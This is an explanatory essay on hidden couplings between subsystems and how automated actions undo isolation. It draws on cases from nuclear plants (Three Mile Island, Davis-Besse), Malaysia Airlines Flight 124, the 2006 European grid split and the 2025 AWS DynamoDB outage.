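# Hidden couplings between subsystems and the unanticipated side effects of automated actions

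## What a hidden coupling is

A hidden coupling is a dependency between two subsystems that is missing from the model, drawing or belief people act on. A subsystem is a part of a larger system that has its own function and that engineers design or operate as a unit, such as a cooling circuit, a backup generator or a customer database. People treat two subsystems as separate because something isolates them, perhaps a shut valve, an open breaker, a network boundary or a missing permission. While they are isolated, a change in one cannot reach the other. An automated action is a change that a controller, a script or an AI agent makes without a person deciding on that particular change. (An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools that change files, databases or other systems.) Such an action can unintentionally end the isolation, often without any part breaking.

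### Two tanks and a valve

Suppose a factory has two water tanks of equal size, side by side. Tank A holds contaminated rinse water and tank B holds clean water. A pipe joins them near the floor, and a motor-driven valve in the pipe is shut. A controller measures the water level in B. It opens the valve when the level drops below 40% of the tank's height and shuts it at 55%. This made sense when both tanks held clean water and A was B's reserve. Then the factory started using A for rinse water, and nobody updated the controller.

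One night a production script pumps water from tank B into a mixing vessel, lowering B's level from 45% to 38%. The controller opens the valve. A's level is 80%, so its water flows into B until B reaches 55% and the valve shuts. By morning the valve is still shut, as shown on the drawing, but B is contaminated and the next batch will be too. The pump and valve worked, and the controller followed its program.

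Some notation helps to keep apart what an action should do and what it does. Write a for an action and s for the state of the whole system just before it: the two levels, the quality of the water in each tank, the position of the valve, and whether the controller is on. The declared effects D(a) are the changes that the action's specification or tool description lists. The actual effects E(a, s) are the changes that follow when the action takes place in state s. Side effects are the actual effects that nobody declared:

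side effects of a in s = E(a, s) \ D(a)

For the script, D(a) contains only a drop of seven percentage points in the level in B. Any other effects depend on the system's state beforehand.

| State s before the pumping | What follows | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| B at 70%, A at 80% and contaminated, controller on | B falls to 63% | None |
| B at 45%, A at 80% and contaminated, controller on | B falls to 38%, the valve opens, A's water refills B to 55% | A falls, B refills, B is contaminated |
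| B at 45%, A at 80% and clean, controller on | The same flows | A falls, B refills |
| B at 45%, A at 20%, controller on | The valve opens and B drains into A until both stand at 29% | B loses more clean water, the valve stays open |
| B at 45%, A at 80% and contaminated, controller off | B falls to 38% | None |

D depends only on the action, because somebody writes the description once, in advance, for every occasion. A careful author could add that water from A will follow if B falls below 40%. But only an author who knew about both the pipe and the controller would think to add this, and then the coupling would no longer be hidden. In one case in the table, the side effects do no harm, which is probably how such an arrangement lasts for years.

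E has no natural limit, since pumping also warms the motor, wears the bearings and adds to the electricity bill. An analyst has to choose which quantities to follow and for how long, and that choice can hide a coupling. If the script's log ends when the pump stops, it records only the declared effect.

### Isolation holds in some states and fails in others

While B stood at 45%, a worker could have poured anything into A without affecting B. The script contains no command that moves the valve, but it changed the level, and at the new level A was no longer isolated from B. So the statement "A is isolated from B" is incomplete unless it specifies in which states.

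Let R(s) be the set of states the system can reach from state s through the actions its people, scripts and controllers may take. Isolation is reliable only if it holds in every state in R(s). A person who sees that the valve is shut has checked only s. Checking the other states by hand soon becomes hopeless, because ten two-position valves and switches allow 1,024 combinations and thirty allow more than a billion, even without counting levels and pressures.

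MTAS's *Cross-Connections and Backpressure*, guidance from an advisory service for Tennessee towns, gives the example of a resident who sprays pesticide through a garden hose. This is normally harmless. But if a water main breaks, or firefighters nearby draw heavily on the supply, the pressure in the main drops and the flow can reverse. Pesticide can then travel back through the hose into the household pipes, even though nothing in the garden has changed. *Cross-Connection Control Manual* (2003), from the US Environmental Protection Agency, defines cross-connections as "actual or potential connections" between drinkable and undrinkable water, so a connection counts even when nothing is flowing the wrong way.

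OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, the US federal workplace standard on servicing machines, is strict on the same point. It requires a mechanical device that "physically prevents the transmission or release of energy", such as a line valve or a manually operated breaker. Push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not qualify, presumably because another signal can reverse them. Workers lock the device so that nobody can operate it. They then release any stored energy and verify the isolation before they begin. If energy could build up again, they must keep verifying. Warning tags provide no physical restraint, and OSHA requires training that covers how they "may evoke a false sense of security".

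In the factory, a lock that holds the valve shut removes every state with an open valve from R(s). The controller can still send its signal, but the valve stays shut. However, the OSHA standard covers servicing and maintenance and mostly excludes normal production, which is when the script runs.

### The nuclear regulator's definitions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, needed a more exact vocabulary because reactor safety depends on having several systems that do not fail together. Designers intend many systems to interact and usually allow for it. But NRC's *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues* recounts that by 1978 a number of plants had had significant events caused by dependencies nobody had intended or recognised, some of them between redundant safety equipment that people believed to be independent.

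The NRC's letter to all licence holders, *Resolution of Unresolved Safety Issue A-17, "Systems Interactions in Nuclear Power Plants"* (1989), defines systems interactions. In a systems interaction, a single credible failure in one system, component or structure leads to actions or inactions in others through "inconspicuous or unanticipated interdependencies". Those actions or inactions are "not necessarily failures" themselves. The interaction is called adverse if it produces an undesirable result.

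The NRC gave "undesirable" a meaning by listing five types of event:

- Redundant parts of a safety system degrade, although the plant's safety analysis took them to be independent.
- Equipment with no safety role degrades a safety system. The Commission notes that this would demonstrate a breakdown in presumed "isolation".
- An accident starts, and the same event degrades equipment needed to deal with it, or deprives operators of critical information.
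- A milder disturbance, such as an automatic reactor shutdown, starts and does the same.
- Operators have to act outside the control room, and the event blocks their way, for instance because fire doors have closed.

These terms are narrower than "hidden coupling". A systems interaction is an event that starts with a failure and spreads along a coupling, whereas the coupling is the dependency itself and may go unused for decades. The two tanks would not qualify because nothing failed, though they might have if a leaking pump seal had caused B's drop to 38%. The Commission deliberately kept the definition narrow because almost any significant event at a nuclear plant could be called a systems interaction, and its staff judged that a very broad reading made the issue unmanageable. That is reasonable for a regulator that has to finish a programme, but it excludes many of the cases in which an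 automated action does exactly what its designers specified and still causes harm.

The letter classifies interactions by how they spread. One class, functional coupling, runs through a shared component or a physical connection, whether electrical, hydraulic, pneumatic or mechanical. For example, if a kettle and a freezer share a circuit breaker, a fault in the kettle can trip the breaker and cause the food to thaw. *Survey and Evaluation of System Interaction Events and Sources* (1985), written for the NRC by Murphy, Casada and colleagues, catalogues examples from reactors. At Arkansas Nuclear One's first unit, two sets of coolers for the reactor building were meant to back each other up, but both drew water from the same half of the service water system, so losing that half would have stopped both.

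Spatial coupling arises when subsystems share a space or sit close together. For example, a burst washing machine hose upstairs can send water into the fuse box below, but neither the plumbing diagram nor the wiring diagram shows both the hose and the fuse box. Murphy and colleagues report that at Arkansas Nuclear One's second unit, a prolonged discharge from the fire suppression system would have sent water into an unprotected room full of safety cables.

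In the class that the NRC calls induced human intervention, one system affects another through a person. A malfunction, such as a false reading, leads an operator to do the wrong thing or prevents the right response. For example, if a faulty gas alarm goes off on a freezing night, the resident may rightly open every window, causing a water pipe to freeze and split. The NRC excludes random human error and sabotage from this class, which it treats as a special case of functional coupling.

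One entry in the catalogue closely resembles the case of the factory's controller. At the Beaver Valley 1 reactor, certain valves let water circulate through the charging pumps, which kept the pumps from overheating. The automatic signal that starts emergency injection also closed those valves, by design. If pressure in the reactor system then rose too high for the pumps to inject water, several of them could overheat and fail. Murphy and colleagues class this case and both Arkansas cases as potential events, so the catalogue shows that the dependencies existed but not that they caused damage.

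Such dependencies stay hidden partly because civil, electrical, mechanical and nuclear specialists each design their own portion of a plant. Operating experience led the NRC to question whether anyone integrated their work well enough. It observed that design teams might have prevented some past events by ensuring that safety systems were independent "under all the conditions of operation", which amounts to isolation throughout R(s).

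### What separates it from component failure and operator error

If the seal in the factory's valve wears through and A seeps into B, a component has failed. Everyone knew about the pipe and trusted the seal. If a worker breaks a posted rule by opening the valve by hand, that is operator error. Replacing the valve fixes the first problem, and training may fix the second, but the controller will still open the valve at 40%.

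Real events mix these causes. In April 1980 the second Arkansas unit lost its entire auxiliary feedwater system, the backup water supply for the steam generators. In a procedural error, someone had left open a valve between the pumps' inlet and a line carrying water drained from the steam generators. Hot water flashed to steam, which disabled the pumps. Murphy and colleagues list this error separately from the dependency, which was that the pumps' inlet connected both to that line and to their normal storage tank. They record the remedy as an administrative or procedural change, which makes the error less likely but does not by itself remove the shared inlet.

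### Perrow's two dimensions

The sociologist Charles Perrow asked which kinds of system are prone to accidents of this sort. He developed his normal accident theory from an analysis of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* describes the theory's two dimensions.

Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system's parts can affect one another in unexpected ways. In a linear system such as an assembly line, a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. A chemical plant, by contrast, may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a disturbance can appear where nobody looks for it. Shared connections, feedback loops, indirect information and limited understanding are typical of complex systems. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a note on the theory for hospital staff, describes these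 as systems in which no single operator can immediately foresee the consequences of a given action.

A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its processes cannot wait, its steps have a fixed order, there is only one way to reach the goal, and the only spare supplies or substitutes are those the designers provided. Coupling and complexity vary independently. A dam is linear and tightly coupled, so people can understand a failure but cannot stop it from spreading to other parts. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because another teacher can stand in for an absent one and a dean can retract a mistaken decision. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled.

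Perrow's "coupling" therefore means something different from the "coupling" in "hidden coupling". A hidden coupling is an unrecognised path, which falls under what Perrow calls complexity. Tightness determines how long people have to respond once something starts to travel along that path. If the factory put a holding tank between A and B and tested its contents for an hour before releasing them, the path would still exist, but the laboratory would have time to catch the rinse water.

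Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Nothing people build is perfect, and occasionally two or more small failures will combine in a way no designer anticipated, defeat the safeguards and cascade. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. In *Normal Accidents*, he argued that precautions add complexity and can create new categories of accident, so more safeguards may not help.

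Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of Perrow's argument but reject his conclusion. They agree that redundancy can backfire, and cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. But they object that Perrow considers only redundancy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity, decouple subsystems or fit interlocks, and many of these measures make a design simpler. They add that engineers can prevent whole classes of accidents without foreseeing each one, just as a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink.

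The objection is strong against the word "unavoidable", but it overstates how far apart the two sides are. Perrow himself recommends redesigning dangerous systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled, and says separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling in air traffic control. The two sides still disagree mainly about what decoupling sacrifices. Perrow expects it to reduce efficiency, sometimes so much that society should give up the system. Dulac and colleagues think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, and treat the rest as a decision about how much risk to accept.

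In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins objects that the theory applies to a very small category of accidents and that its concepts are ill-defined. Perrow concedes much of the first point. He says that neither Bhopal nor Chernobyl was truly a system accident, and that preventable component failures cause far more accidents. The literature gives some support to the second point, since Dulac and colleagues say that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, but Perrow's example of a dam is tightly coupled without being interactively complex.

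Remedies for hidden couplings differ in how much someone has to know beforehand. The factory can remove the pipe between A and B only if someone knows that it exists and that it matters. Switching to a harmless rinsing agent would protect B from contamination through any path, including paths missing from the drawings.

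## How automatic control in physical plant undoes an isolation

The factory's controller opened the valve because of a correct reading of the level in B, but that reading gave no information about A, where the contamination was. Automatic controls in real plant have undone isolation in a similar way, by at least four mechanisms. Two of the cases come from nuclear reactors, one from an airliner and one from the European power grid.

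### Sump pumps and an open building at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure in the reactor's cooling water had meanwhile risen, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. Steam and water flowed through the valve into a drain tank on the floor of the containment building, the strong outer structure meant to contain anything that escapes from the reactor.

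The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck and stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A light in the control room showed that the electric power used to open the valve was off, so the operators assumed that the valve had shut. They believed that the reactor's coolant was isolated from the drain tank while coolant was pouring into the tank.

The coolant soon reached a second boundary, the wall of the building. Water overflowed from the tank into the sump, a pit that normally collects minor leaks. An alarm signalled high water there at 4:11, and four minutes later a disc on the tank burst under the pressure and released more water. The sump pumps start automatically when the water reaches a set level, and they send it to a tank in the auxiliary building next door. That morning they started as usual and pumped water from the reactor out of the building.

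Isolating the containment building meant closing the valves in the pipes that pass through its wall. At this reactor, that happened automatically when pressure inside the building rose by about 4 pounds per square inch. Neither high radiation nor the start of emergency injection triggered it. Steam was raising the pressure, but the operators turned on the building's coolers and fans, which would have held it down. The building was not isolated until shortly before 8 a.m.

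This path closed much earlier because a control room operator intervened. Edward Frederick heard that the sump held more than six feet of water. He did not know where it came from and did not want to pump possibly radioactive water out of the building, so he recommended stopping the pumps. They stopped at about 4:39, by which time they may have moved as much as 8,000 gallons (30 cubic metres).

This water was only slightly radioactive, because the fuel was still largely intact. The first signs of ruptured fuel cladding appeared around 6 a.m., well over an hour after the pumps stopped. Investigators attributed most of the radioactive release to the let-down system, which draws coolant from the reactor into the auxiliary building for cleaning and storage. It kept carrying coolant after the fuel had failed, and gas leaked from the equipment connected to it. The sump pumps contributed little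 to the release because they stopped before the cladding ruptured. Nothing in their controls would have prevented them from pumping out far more dangerous water two hours later.

The accident probably began with a coupling between the plant's water and compressed-air systems. A crew had been using a mixture of water and air to clear a blocked pipe in the equipment that purifies the feedwater. A faulty valve let some water into the compressed-air system that opens and closes that equipment's valves. The valves suddenly closed, which probably stopped the feed pumps. Water had got into the same air system at least twice before.

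Isolating the building sooner, on any sign of trouble, might have helped, and after the accident the NRC did require plants to use more than one kind of signal to trigger isolation. But isolation also cuts off useful flows, as happened a year later when a false signal triggered it at another reactor.

### Emergency pumps that switch to an empty sump

If a pipe breaks in a pressurised water reactor, emergency pumps first inject borated water from a large storage tank. Boron absorbs neutrons and helps to keep the reactor shut down. The water runs out through the break and collects in a sump at the bottom of the containment building. Before the tank is empty, the pumps have to start drawing from the sump instead and recirculate the water. At some plants operators make the switch by hand, and at others a low level in the tank triggers it.

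The NRC's *Issue 24*, a record of the regulator's study of this switch, explains that if the switch comes too late, the tank runs out and the pumps are lost. If it comes too early, the sump may not hold enough water to supply them, and during normal operation or refuelling the sump may hold none.

For this reason the NRC describes the switch as a function without an "always preferred" failure mode. A reactor trip, which shuts down the nuclear reaction, does have one. If the trip logic loses power or becomes unreliable, it should insert the control rods, because a needless shutdown is much safer than a missed one. Designers can therefore arrange for every fault to lead to a trip. They can't do the same for the pump switch, because whichever way its logic fails, the failure does harm in some state of the plant.

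The regulator suggested that other functions may share this property, including containment isolation, the logic that identifies and isolates a faulty steam generator, and the interlocks that separate low-pressure equipment from the high-pressure reactor system. Isolating the wrong steam generator removes a healthy source of cooling. Interlocks can expose weak pipes to high pressure if they open at the wrong time, or interrupt cooling if they close at the wrong time.

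#### Why a tripped channel can be unsafe

Safety logic usually works by voting. Suppose four channels each measure the level in the storage tank, and the pumps switch to the sump when any two read low. A channel also votes "low" if it loses power or if technicians leave it tripped during a test. According to the NRC, leaving a channel tripped during testing was fairly common practice, and people assumed that the plant was then in a "safe" condition.

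For a reactor trip, the assumption is reasonable. With one vote already cast, any one of the other three channels can shut the reactor down, so it is even less likely to keep running in a real emergency. For the pump switch, the same step means that a single false signal can cut off the plant's cooling water.

To estimate the size of the effect, let p be the probability that a working channel trips falsely during the test, and q the probability that it does not respond when the tank really is low. Assume that the channels fail independently and that p and q are both one in a thousand. Technicians could also bypass the channel, so that it casts no vote and the two required votes must come from the other three.

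| Condition of the four channels | Chance of a false switch | Chance of missing a real low level |
|---|---|---|
| All working, two votes needed | 6p², or 6 in a million | 4q³, or 4 in a billion |
| One left tripped, one more vote needed | 3p, or 3 in a thousand | q³, or 1 in a billion |
| One bypassed, two of three votes needed | 3p², or 3 in a million | 3q², or 3 in a million |

Compared with having all four channels working, leaving one tripped makes a false switch about 500 times as likely and cuts the already tiny chance of missing a real low level to a quarter. Bypassing the channel avoids the increase in false switches but makes a missed low level about 750 times as likely. The better choice depends on whether the plant currently needs the emergency pumps to be ready or to keep running as they are. The figures assume the channels fail independently, which they did not in the most serious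 case on record.

#### Davis-Besse in April 1980

On 19 April 1980 the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio was shut down for refuelling. Its fuel still gave off heat, and one pump was circulating coolant to remove it. The second cooling loop was out of service for maintenance. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-20* (1980) describes what followed.

Because so much equipment was under maintenance, a single electrical source was feeding both channel 1 and channel 3 of the safety logic. At 2 p.m. a short to ground opened a breaker, and both channels lost power. Each loss counted as a vote, and two votes out of four were enough to start all five emergency responses at once, although nothing had happened except a loss of power.

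One of these responses isolated the containment and closed off the running pump's normal supply from the reactor. Another connected the pump to the storage tank. A third, meant for a low tank level, connected the pump to the sump, which was dry. While the valves were moving, water could also drain by gravity from the tank into the sump.

An operator stopped the pump two minutes later to avoid spilling coolant through an open access cover and a temporary plastic tube. At 2:44 the operators started it again, found air in the suction line, and stopped it to prevent damage. They had to vent the line before restoring the flow at 4:25. By then the coolant had warmed from about 35°C to 77°C. Other reactors had lost this kind of cooling before, but the NRC noted that in every other instance operators had restored it before the coolant passed its specified temperature limit.

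The plant's staff had disconnected the breakers of the high-pressure injection pumps and the containment spray pumps so that the pumps could not start by mistake during refuelling, but they had not taken a similar precaution against the switchover to the sump. The NRC thought that closing the sump valves and opening their breakers would have reduced the event to, at most, a minor interruption. The plant later took both steps, which amounts to the kind of lockout OSHA requires.

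The regulator also criticised the voting scheme, in which any of the six possible pairs of channels could trigger a response. An alternative scheme requires one odd-numbered and one even-numbered channel, which leaves four pairs, and would not have responded to the loss of channels 1 and 3. However, it also does not respond to a real emergency if both odd channels or both even ones are dead, whereas two-of-four logic still responds if any two channels fail.

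#### Davis-Besse again in December

On 5 December 1980 it happened again, with the reactor shut down but still hot and at high pressure. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 80-44* (1980) traces the event to an indicator lamp. Technicians looking for electrical faults in the safety logic had removed power from channel 3. When they restored it, a lamp did not light, so they tried to replace it with one from a spare slot. As they removed the spare, it drew an arc. Channels 1 and 3 shared a connection, and the arc knocked out a power supply in channel 1. Some of channel 3's trips were still in place from the earlier power cut, so the logic again had two channels indicating a low tank level.

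This time about 15,000 gallons (57 cubic metres) drained from the tank into the sump in a minute and a half, without being pumped. The tank's valves begin to close only when the sump's valves are fully open, presumably so that the pumps always have a supply. While both sets are open, the tank and the sump are connected, and if the sump is empty, the tank drains into it. A drawing that shows the valves only in their positions before or after the switch would not show this path.

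None of the water entered the reactor because the pressure there was higher than the pumps could deliver. The operator stopped the pumps before air could get into them. Since channels 1 and 3 are both odd, the alternative voting scheme would have prevented this event too.

The December event resembles the tripped-channel case in the table. Channel 3 already counted as one vote, though nobody had deliberately left it tripped for a test, so one further fault was enough. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-25* (1979) reports a similar combination at the Turkey Point plant in Florida, where a voltage spike on one protection channel completed a two-of-three vote during a routine test of another. The function there was a reactor trip, so the reactor shut down, which was the preferred failure. Even so, the trip led to the loss of the plant's outside power supply. A failure mode that is preferred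 for one function may still disturb other subsystems.

#### The other events, and what automation is worth

Murphy and colleagues found three more events of this type besides the one in April. The largest loss of water occurred at the second Arkansas reactor during start-up tests in September 1978. A transformer failure cut power to both sets of safety equipment. All power to the vital instruments then failed, partly because staff had wrongly set the switches for the alternate power sources, according to Murphy and colleagues. The safety logic started emergency injection and began the switch to the sump too soon, and the tank lost 50,000 gallons.

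In August 1981, a testing error triggered the automatic switchover to the sump at Sequoyah's second reactor in Tennessee, which was shut down and cold. The switchover opened a valve between the sump and a cooling loop that was in use, and 7,800 gallons of the reactor's coolant drained away. In December 1982, the switchover signal at San Onofre's third reactor in California followed the loss of two power supplies that were supposed to be independent. Investigators found that unplugging one 40-pin connector would trigger both injection and the switchover.

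These events might suggest leaving the switch to people. The NRC compared the options and estimated how often failures of the switch would contribute to a core melt:

| Method | Estimated core melts per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| By hand | 3.1 |
| Partly automatic | 1.6 |
| Fully automatic | 1.3 |

By this estimate, automation more than halves the risk, even after false switches offset some of the benefit. But the estimated rate of false switches is based on event reports from 1987 to 1990, so it leaves out all four events at Davis-Besse in 1980. The agency also called its uncertainties very large.

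Brideau, Comes and colleagues (1996), in *Estimated Net Value and Uncertainty for Automating ECCS Switchover at PWRs*, analyzed the manual procedure instruction by instruction. They estimated that a partly automatic system would prevent 17 cases of core damage per million reactor-years, more than ten times the earlier figure. An important part of the manual risk came from operators mistakenly disabling both redundant sets of pumps at once, so people can undo independence as well. Brideau and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the costs did not justify the change, and the NRC closed the issue in 1995 without new requirements. In its review criteria, the NRC continued to prefer an automatic switch but to accept a manual one under certain conditions. This seems sensible for a function that can do harm either way, although we can learn little about the true size of the risk from two estimates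 so far apart.

#### Other functions that can fail in either direction

Fire sprinklers seem to belong on the regulator's list, although it omits them. A sprinkler is dangerous if it stays off during a fire, but it can also wet the pumps below it if it goes off without one. At the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, a maintenance error set off sprinklers that disabled the motors of the core spray pumps, which people had believed were protected from water. At Dresden's second reactor in Illinois, a high room temperature set off the sprinklers, and water entered the lubricating oil of an emergency injection system. Murphy and colleagues point out that rooms with safety equipment would probably be hottest during an accident. Heat detectors could then release water onto that equipment when the plant most needs it.

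Even where a preferred failure mode exists, designers can rely on it too much. In boiling water reactors, compressed air holds certain valves in the shutdown system in position. Designers assumed that if the air supply failed, the air would bleed off completely and the system would go to its safe state. They therefore classed the air supply as unrelated to safety, and nobody analysed a partial loss of pressure. The NRC describes how such a loss could leave water in the volume that receives the water displaced by the control rods, making it harder for the rods to go in. Designers had earlier made the same omission with the electrical supply, considering a complete loss of voltage but not a voltage that was too low or too high.

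### The accelerometer that came back on Flight 124

At Davis-Besse, the control logic counted dead channels as votes. On Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a sensor that had been excluded from the calculation began to affect it again.

A Boeing 777 measures its motion with a unit that contains six accelerometers. The unit compares their readings and stops using any accelerometer that gives implausible values. In June 2001, an accelerometer in one aircraft's unit failed and began to give falsely high readings. The unit excluded it and remained in service, as the design allowed. For the next four years, software alone isolated the faulty sensor from the flight controls.

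On 1 August 2005 the aircraft was climbing out of Perth towards Kuala Lumpur when a second accelerometer failed. The unit had to calculate its measurements from a different combination of sensors. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that a software error let the unit use the accelerometer that had failed in 2001. The unit then sent false values to the autopilot, the primary flight computer and other systems.

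The aircraft pitched up and climbed to about 41,000 feet. Its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning went off. The cockpit displays showed simultaneous warnings that the aircraft was flying too fast and too slow. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the automatic throttle commanded more thrust, and he had to counter it by hand. The crew returned to Perth and landed safely.

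The first failure had been harmless for years, and the second alone should have been harmless too, since the unit was designed to survive such failures. The danger arose when the unit's handling of the second failure undid the earlier exclusion of the first accelerometer. Testing before certification had not revealed the error. A test would have needed both failures in the right order, and the number of such sequences grows quickly. With six accelerometers, there are 6 possible single failures but 30 possible ordered pairs, without counting differences in how each fails or how long the first has been out of use.

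Fault handling can also spread a fault in reactors whose charging pumps, which maintain the coolant supply, draw from a shared tank. If the tank's level gauge wrongly shows that it is full, the control system stops the flow into it. The running pump drains the tank and fails for lack of water. A standby pump, meant to replace a broken one, then starts automatically and fails in the same way, because the false reading also blocks the switch to another water source. Murphy and colleagues record five plants that found this possibility in their designs. In 1982, the St. Lucie plant in Florida lost all its charging pumps because a gauge on such a tank failed.

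### Wind turbines that reconnected themselves

On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass beneath it. The remaining lines had to carry more power. Shortly after 10 p.m. one of them overloaded and disconnected automatically, and others followed within seconds. The continental grid split into three parts. In the west, which now had too little generation, automatic equipment cut off more than 15 million households to stop the frequency from falling further.

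The north-eastern part had the opposite problem, too much power. Much of the wind power in northern Germany was now cut off from its customers in the west. When generators supply more than consumers use, the frequency rises, and here it rose from 50 to about 51.4 hertz. Many wind turbines disconnected at this point, as their settings required, which helped bring the frequency down.

The turbines were also set to reconnect automatically once voltage and frequency had returned to an acceptable range. They did so without instruction from the grid operators, who could not control them. The area still had more generation than it needed, and the returning turbines added to the surplus. Operators had to reduce the output of other power stations to compensate, while power flows put some lines at risk of overload. UCTE, then the association of continental grid operators, said in its final report that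 this uncontrolled reconnection was one of the factors that made the situation worse. It called for grid operators to have better information about such generators and more control over them.

The rule is sensible for a single turbine. Most disturbances are brief and local, and a turbine that waited for a telephone call after each one would waste a lot of electricity. The rule fails when thousands of turbines follow it at once. The frequency was close to normal partly because the turbines were off, so each one that came back helped push it away from normal.

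A turbine's open breaker was therefore no better evidence of isolation than the shut valve in the factory, because the breaker could close again without anyone deciding to close it.

### What the four cases share

In each case, the automation responded to a signal that was normally a reasonable sign of some condition. It then changed a connection, or moved something through one, but had no information about the fact that made this harmful.

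| Case | Signal | Whether the signal was true | The missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | High water in the sump | True | The water came from the reactor |
| Davis-Besse | Low level in the storage tank | False | The channels had lost power or were already tripped |
| Flight 124 | Acceleration of the aircraft | False | The reading came from a sensor that had failed in 2001 |
| Wind turbines | Frequency back in the acceptable range | True | The area still had too much generation |

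Better sensors would therefore have helped at Davis-Besse and on Flight 124, but not at Three Mile Island or on the grid. In those two cases, the automation needed a second condition before acting, such as a check on where the water came from or permission from someone who could see the whole area.

The role of component failure differs too. The wind turbines and sump pumps worked as designed, although a valve stuck during the accident involving the pumps. At Davis-Besse and on Flight 124, a component failed first, but the harm came from logic meant to handle failures safely. Replacing the broken parts would have left that logic in place. The pumps at Davis-Besse switched again eight months later because of a different fault in the same two channels.

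People stopped the harm in most of these cases, but the time they had varied widely. The sump pumps at Three Mile Island ran for about half an hour before anyone shut them off. At Davis-Besse in December, the tank lost its 15,000 gallons in 90 seconds. The pilot of Flight 124 had to act at once, with contradictory displays. The grid operators had longer, but they could not command the turbines and had to adjust everything else.

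A physical lock protects against both a false signal and a true one that arrives at the wrong time, so it would have worked in more of these cases than any improvement to the sensors. But it can only stay in place while nobody needs the function it blocks. Davis-Besse could leave the sump valves without power during refuelling. By December the reactor was hot and under pressure, and a leak could have made the emergency pumps necessary, so the valves had power again and the false signal could move them.

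## How automation spreads faults through software infrastructure

Joining two pieces of software takes much less work than buying and laying the pipe between the factory's two tanks. A program that knows another program's name and has permission to call it can come to depend on it through one line of code. An inspector who walks the floor can find the pipe, but would see no sign of the software dependency.

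Most such dependencies arise from things that programs share. Programs find one another by name, so they depend on whatever maintains the list of names. They read settings from common configuration, where one edit can change thousands of machines. They prove their identity with credentials that another service issues and renews, so a healthy program can stop working when its credential expires. They pass work to each other through queues, where the backlog from one fault can overload a program that the fault did not directly affect. Monitoring only takes readings, but other automation acts on them, for example by removing a server that fails a health check.

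Housing systems in separate buildings also protects them less from a wrong record than from a flood, because the record can quickly reach every building whose systems read it.

### An empty address record at Amazon

Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces the outage to the automation that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines.

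DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these entries. They point to a large and changing fleet of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. Two programs keep the entries current. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan listing the load balancers each name should point to. The Enactor applies the plan. Three copies run independently in separate groups of data centres, so that losing one group does not stop the updates. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

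That night, two of the Enactors raced:

1. Enactor 1 passed the check and started working through the names, but it was unusually slow because it had to retry several updates.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans.
3. Enactor 2 took one of the newer plans, applied it quickly to every name, and started a clean-up that deletes plans much older than its own.
4. At the same moment, Enactor 1 reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one.
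5. The clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the plan in use. Every address under the name disappeared.

The empty record appeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Deleting the active plan had also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They identified the source by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

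Each of the three Enactors could run without the others, but they all wrote to the same records. Enactor 1's check was correct when it was made, but out of date by the time Enactor 1 updated the records for DynamoDB's name. The design was safe whenever the Enactors finished promptly, which is probably why the defect had stayed hidden.

### What the missing address set off

The rest of the recovery took almost 12 hours because the outage had changed other subsystems in ways that restoring the address did not reverse.

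EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, uses a management program that holds a lease on each physical machine. Every few minutes the program must check the machine, and the check needs DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually expired. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new ones on machines without a lease. Once DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the management program's hosts, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 all the leases were back.

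New virtual servers could now start, but the system that gives them their network settings had a backlog, so some went into service before they could communicate. Load balancers run health checks on the servers behind them, and these checks failed even though the servers were healthy. Automation removed the servers from DNS, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This constant switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that took even more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned the failover off, and all the healthy capacity came back. The automation was meant to protect customers from broken servers but had removed working ones, much as the German wind turbines added to a surplus by following their reconnection rule.

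AWS divides its business into regions partly to contain faults, but some effects of the outage spread beyond one region. Redshift, its data warehouse service, had a defect that made it look up user groups through Northern Virginia, so some customers worldwide could not run queries for about an hour and a half. The support centre moved to another region as designed but still locked out legitimate customers, because it could bypass an account-data subsystem only if that subsystem failed to respond, and that night the subsystem returned invalid data. Outside AWS, heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

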